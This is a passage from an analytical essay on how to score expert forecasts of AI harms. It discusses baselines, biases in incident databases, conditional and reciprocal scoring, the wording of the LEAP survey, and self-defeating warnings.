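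Some harms have never happened, so they have no base rate. By a common rule of thumb, an event that has happened s times in n years has a chance of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of happening in the next year. For a harm that has never occurred, the rule gives 1/6, or about 17%, if the period is four years of widespread chatbot use, and 1/102, or about 1%, if it is a century of industrial accidents. An organiser who can choose the period after the survey can make almost any panel look skilled, so the survey should state the baseline with the question.

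The baselines for forecasts of quantities are no change and the recent trend. The AI Incident Database, a public record of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, listed 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025 when Stanford HAI compiled its report. The no-change forecast for 2026 is 362, and repeating the same growth rate gives about 562. If a panel forecasts 450 and the count is 550, the panel misses by 100 and the trend forecast by about 12. Individual forecasters in the 2022 existential risk tournament failed to beat simple baselines like these, so any survey that omits them will probably exaggerate its panel's skill.

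### What could settle a question about harm

Political risk insurers can check a rating against claims, but AI has no comparable record, and news reports are the main substitute. Editors review every entry in the AI Incident Database. The OECD uses software to compile a larger collection. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. Language models then sort the AI stories into incidents, in which AI led to harm; hazards, in which it plausibly could; and unrelated events. The monitor's monthly count of incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026, according to Stanford HAI.

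Both series have risen quickly, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that a count can rise because people use AI more, because each use does more harm, or because people report a larger share of the harms. The database's count rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. If people had used AI 40% more and the share of harms that journalists reported had grown by 10%, the count would have risen by 54% (1.4 × 1.1 = 1.54) even with no change in the harm per use. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told TIME that the rise partly reflects more media scrutiny, though he still considers news one of the best public sources on AI's harms.

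Reporting can also fall as AI becomes ordinary. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, warns that attention inflates the database's count and that journalists may then lose interest in routine failures. A panel's alarming forecast would then look right while attention was high and wrong after it faded. News interest also shifts between types of harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's stories into 14 themes and finds that some themes' share of the coverage has grown while others' has shrunk.

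Counts of incidents reported in the news suit some questions much better than others. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children and found that such records favour sudden, visible events. Harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event for a journalist to report, so a panel's correct forecast that many more children would become dependent on chatbots could be scored as a false alarm. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, reports that the databases also over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Testing company safety grades against raw incident counts would therefore partly measure which companies journalists write about.

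A single database entry can also cover many harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for their question about chatbots and self-harm and found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Nine of the 12 were individual cases or safety tests, while the other three summarised harms to much larger numbers of people. Counting the harms inside each entry gave 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. A forecast of tenfold growth would therefore be too high for the number of entries and far too low for the number of harms.

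Questions based on the OECD's monitor can be hard to score. The OECD changed its method in November 2024 and is reclassifying older events with the new one, so past totals may change. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to be counted as a separate event, so one long scandal could add several incidents. The OECD's description also gives two different averages for incidents and hazards, about 10 a day and about 30 a day. The AI Incident Database revises earlier years as well, and Our World in Data warns in *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) that its figures may not match the latest totals. A good question therefore names the series, the definition and the date on which someone will read the number, and the organiser saves a copy of the data that day.

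Organisers can reduce reporting bias without waiting for perfect data:

- They can ask about events so severe that the press would hardly miss them, such as ten deaths in one accident.
- They can use records that officials require for every case. Mengesha and colleagues rank direct records such as vehicle crash filings above estimates pieced together from the news.
- They can ask about change instead of level. If a database catches 5% of harms in both years, the growth it shows is correct. If the share rises from 5% to 8%, the growth factor comes out 60% too high.
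- They can leave time for late reports. The AI Incident Database publishes the gap between each incident and its first report, so an organiser can see how long to wait.

Governments could do more, because some now require companies to report incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of certain systems must tell the authorities about serious incidents, but nobody is required to combine or publish the reports. Mengesha and colleagues note that California's rules cover only a handful of developers and the most serious events, and require no public disclosure. New York's similar law takes effect in 2027. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required reports specific to AI. A regulator could help forecasters by publishing yearly totals by type of harm, which would be enough to score a survey, while keeping every report confidential.

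Companies have the best information but a strong reason not to share it. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, writes that a written record of harm may become evidence in a lawsuit against the company that wrote it. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, advises governments to begin with security incidents, where officials and companies are already used to sharing information. A data series that began with these incidents could settle questions about AI and hacking years before comparable data existed on harms such as bad medical advice. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries for other models, including the reporting of near misses. Near-miss reports would give forecasters many more outcomes than accidents do.

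### Scoring what nobody can check in time

No incident series will settle a forecast about 2100 soon enough to be useful, so one option is to find an earlier event on which people with different long-term views disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute asked in its 2022 tournament whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for warning about superintelligent machines, would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%. If Bostrom does affirm it, the outcome favours the experts by 9 to 1, and someone who had trusted the two groups equally should move to 90% in favour of the experts. If he doesn't, which both groups thought far more likely, the outcome favours the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, and that person's trust in the experts should fall from 50% to 48%.

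An indicator is more useful when the groups disagree more and neither forecast is close to zero. If one group gave an event 60% and the other 20%, its occurrence would shift the odds 3 to 1 toward the first group, and its absence would shift them 2 to 1 toward the second. Worried and unworried participants in the tournament mostly agreed about the near future, which suggests that such questions are hard to find. Even with a perfect indicator, a group could be right about 2030 and wrong about what follows from it.

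Organisers who want to help governments often use conditional questions, such as the chance of a disaster if AI developers need a licence and the chance if they don't. The difference between the two answers can badly misstate the effect of licensing. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses mask mandates in the pandemic to explain the problem. A forecaster who believes that mandates save lives might still forecast more deaths with a mandate than without one, because they expect governments to impose mandates mainly where deaths are high.

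The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI is equally likely to prove dangerous or manageable, and that licences would halve the risk in both cases:

| | Dangerous AI | Manageable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government requires licences | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of disaster without licences | 40% | 4% |
| Chance of disaster with licences | 20% | 2% |

If the government requires licences, the forecaster learns that AI is probably dangerous, and the chance of disaster is (0.8 × 20% + 0.1 × 2%)/(0.8 + 0.1), or 18%. If it doesn't, the chance is (0.2 × 40% + 0.9 × 4%)/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 10.5%. A politician comparing these two honest answers would conclude that licences raise the risk by about 70%.

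Karger and colleagues recommend asking instead what would happen if the government adopted the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. The forecaster can't treat the policy as a clue about other conditions, so the answers, 11% with licences and 22% without, show its true effect. But governments rarely adopt a policy at random on the day of a survey, so nobody can check these answers against an outcome.

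Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring for such cases. An organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their answer is to the other group's median. A forecaster who believes the other group is competent and trying hard should expect its median to be near the truth, so their honest estimate is also their best guess at that median.

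They tested the idea on ten questions with checkable answers, using 1,284 people recruited online. Participants who earned money for predicting superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as those scored against the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than people with no reward for accuracy. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out a limit of this test. The participants were predicting people they had reason to think were much better forecasters than themselves, while specialists on an AI panel would be predicting their equals. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways of rewarding answers that nobody can check and judged the evidence too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet.

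Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can also agree on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who earn a prize only if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. If all three say zero, or all copy 100 million from a quick search, none of them gains by thinking harder. Karger and colleagues argue that one forecaster known to work hard can prevent this, because the others then have to match a careful answer. In an experiment that Lehmann describes, players of a related game quickly learned to coordinate on false reports, and were less honest than players who received a flat fee.

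Another weakness is that a forecaster who alone knows a fact gains nothing from it if the other group will miss it. Karger and colleagues answer that a large group will probably find it. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of discovering the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That is reassuring for facts in an obscure article, but a specialist at an AI company may know things that nobody outside the company could find.

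Reciprocal scoring also can't correct a mistake both groups share. In the 2022 tournament the superforecasters and the domain experts both underestimated AI, so two panels drawn from them would have rewarded each other for low forecasts. It also rewards people for thinking about what others will say, which undermines the reason for collecting answers separately. Its advantage for forecasts of catastrophe is that it pays forecasters straight away. Lehmann observes that an expert who is paid only if a firm survives the quarter has every reason to put its chance of bankruptcy at zero, and an expert on global disasters is in the same position. An organiser could use reciprocal scoring for questions about distant disasters and give the same people enough checkable questions to reveal whether they share a bias.

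### The LEAP question about the speed of AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey shows how easily such a question can confuse readers. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked respondents what percentage of LEAP's panellists would then choose each one as the best match for what had happened. In November 2025 the institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress, although the experts had forecast each scenario's share of the vote, not its probability.

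Bouchard compared forecasting the share of a panel that will choose an answer to forecasting an election, where a 55% share of the vote is very different from a 55% chance of winning. Experts with quite different beliefs can give the same forecast. Suppose one expert sees a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 80% of panellists to say "rapid" if it happens and 10% to say so if it doesn't. The expert's best single answer is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 10 = 24%. Another expert is sure that progress will be moderate but expects 24% of the panel to choose "rapid", and so gives the same answer.

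Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended asking about the panel's vote. People may disagree in 2030 about which scenario happened, and a vote gives the institute a result that it can score and reward. This reason is sound, since people already disagree about the slow scenario. Murphy mentioned that some respondents thought AI had already reached it, while Bouchard found even that scenario extremely ambitious. The slow scenario included household robots that load dishwashers, and AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. The institute accepted the criticism of its wording, and by 2 December the report described the 23% as the expected share of panellists.

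Bouchard also complained that respondents had no option for little or no progress, so the lowest scenario may have pulled their expectations upward. Rewording couldn't fix this, but the institute could have measured the effect by giving half of the panel an extra scenario. It could also have asked each expert directly for the probability of rapid progress, alongside the expected vote. Prizes would still depend only on the vote forecast, but readers would have the probability that most of them thought they were getting.

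### Rare disasters, distant dates and successful warnings

Catastrophes are too rare to show whether a panel's estimates of them are right, so it is best to score panels on many smaller harms. Suppose one panel gives each of 100 harmful events a 2% chance of happening within a year, and another gives each a 6% chance. The first panel expects two events and the second expects six. An organiser could side with the first panel if four or fewer events happen, and with the second if five or more do. This rule would reject the first panel about 5% of the time if it was right, and the second a little over a quarter of the time if it was right. That makes it a useful test after one year, whereas a global disaster might not happen for centuries.

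The test assumes that the 100 events are independent, but AI harms often aren't. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* notes that a single platform can generate many incidents, and one flaw in a widely used model could cause dozens of the 100 events. Organisers can spread their questions over different companies, countries and types of harm, but the questions will still cover systems built on the same few models. A larger problem is that data on small accidents can't show whether people who are good at forecasting accidents that kill ten can also forecast disasters that kill millions.

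Accuracy in the short run may not carry over to the long run either. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to views on long-term risk, although few of the scored questions concerned AI. The Forecasting Research Institute expects to learn more in 2030, when the next group of questions resolves and it can compare the views of people who were accurate over eight years. The nuclear specialists whom Tetlock and colleagues studied kept their advantage from ten years to 25, which is somewhat encouraging, but only for that subject.

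AI forecasting benchmarks add little here because most of their evidence comes from questions about the near future. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* makes this point about ForecastBench. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in saying this, but questions with near deadlines do resolve first. An organiser can at least ask the same question for one, three, ten and 25 years ahead and publish how skill falls over longer horizons. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* argues that better forecasts would save an enormous expected number of lives even if only forecasts one to five years ahead improved. If so, surveys are worth scoring whether or not short-run skill extends to 2100, though their publishers shouldn't present a good short-run record as evidence of skill at forecasting extinction.

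Warnings that lead to effective action are hard to score because they can look like false alarms. Asking for the risk both with and without a government response partly solves this. Suppose a panel puts the chance of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid at 20% if nothing changes and at 5% if the government makes utilities adopt a particular defence. If the utilities adopt it, the organiser scores only the 5% estimate, so the panel isn't penalised for the warning. But nobody can then check the 20% estimate that led the government to act.

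A panel could instead give one probability that already allows for the response to its own forecast, but this is only sometimes possible. If the risk is 20% when the panel publishes nothing, and falls by 0.75 points for every point in the published forecast, then a forecast of p is correct when p = 20 − 0.75p, which gives about 11.4%. But if the government acts only when the forecast exceeds 10%, and its action cuts the risk from 20% to 5%, no forecast can be correct, because any forecast above 10% lowers the risk to 5% and any other forecast leaves it at 20%.

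Organisers could get around this by sealing a random selection of forecasts until the events are over, which would show how accurate the panel is when nobody can act on its warnings. That would work for questions about test scores or company revenue, and perhaps for minor harms. It would be indefensible to seal forecasts of a grave danger that someone could still prevent, so scores will be least reliable for the most important forecasts.
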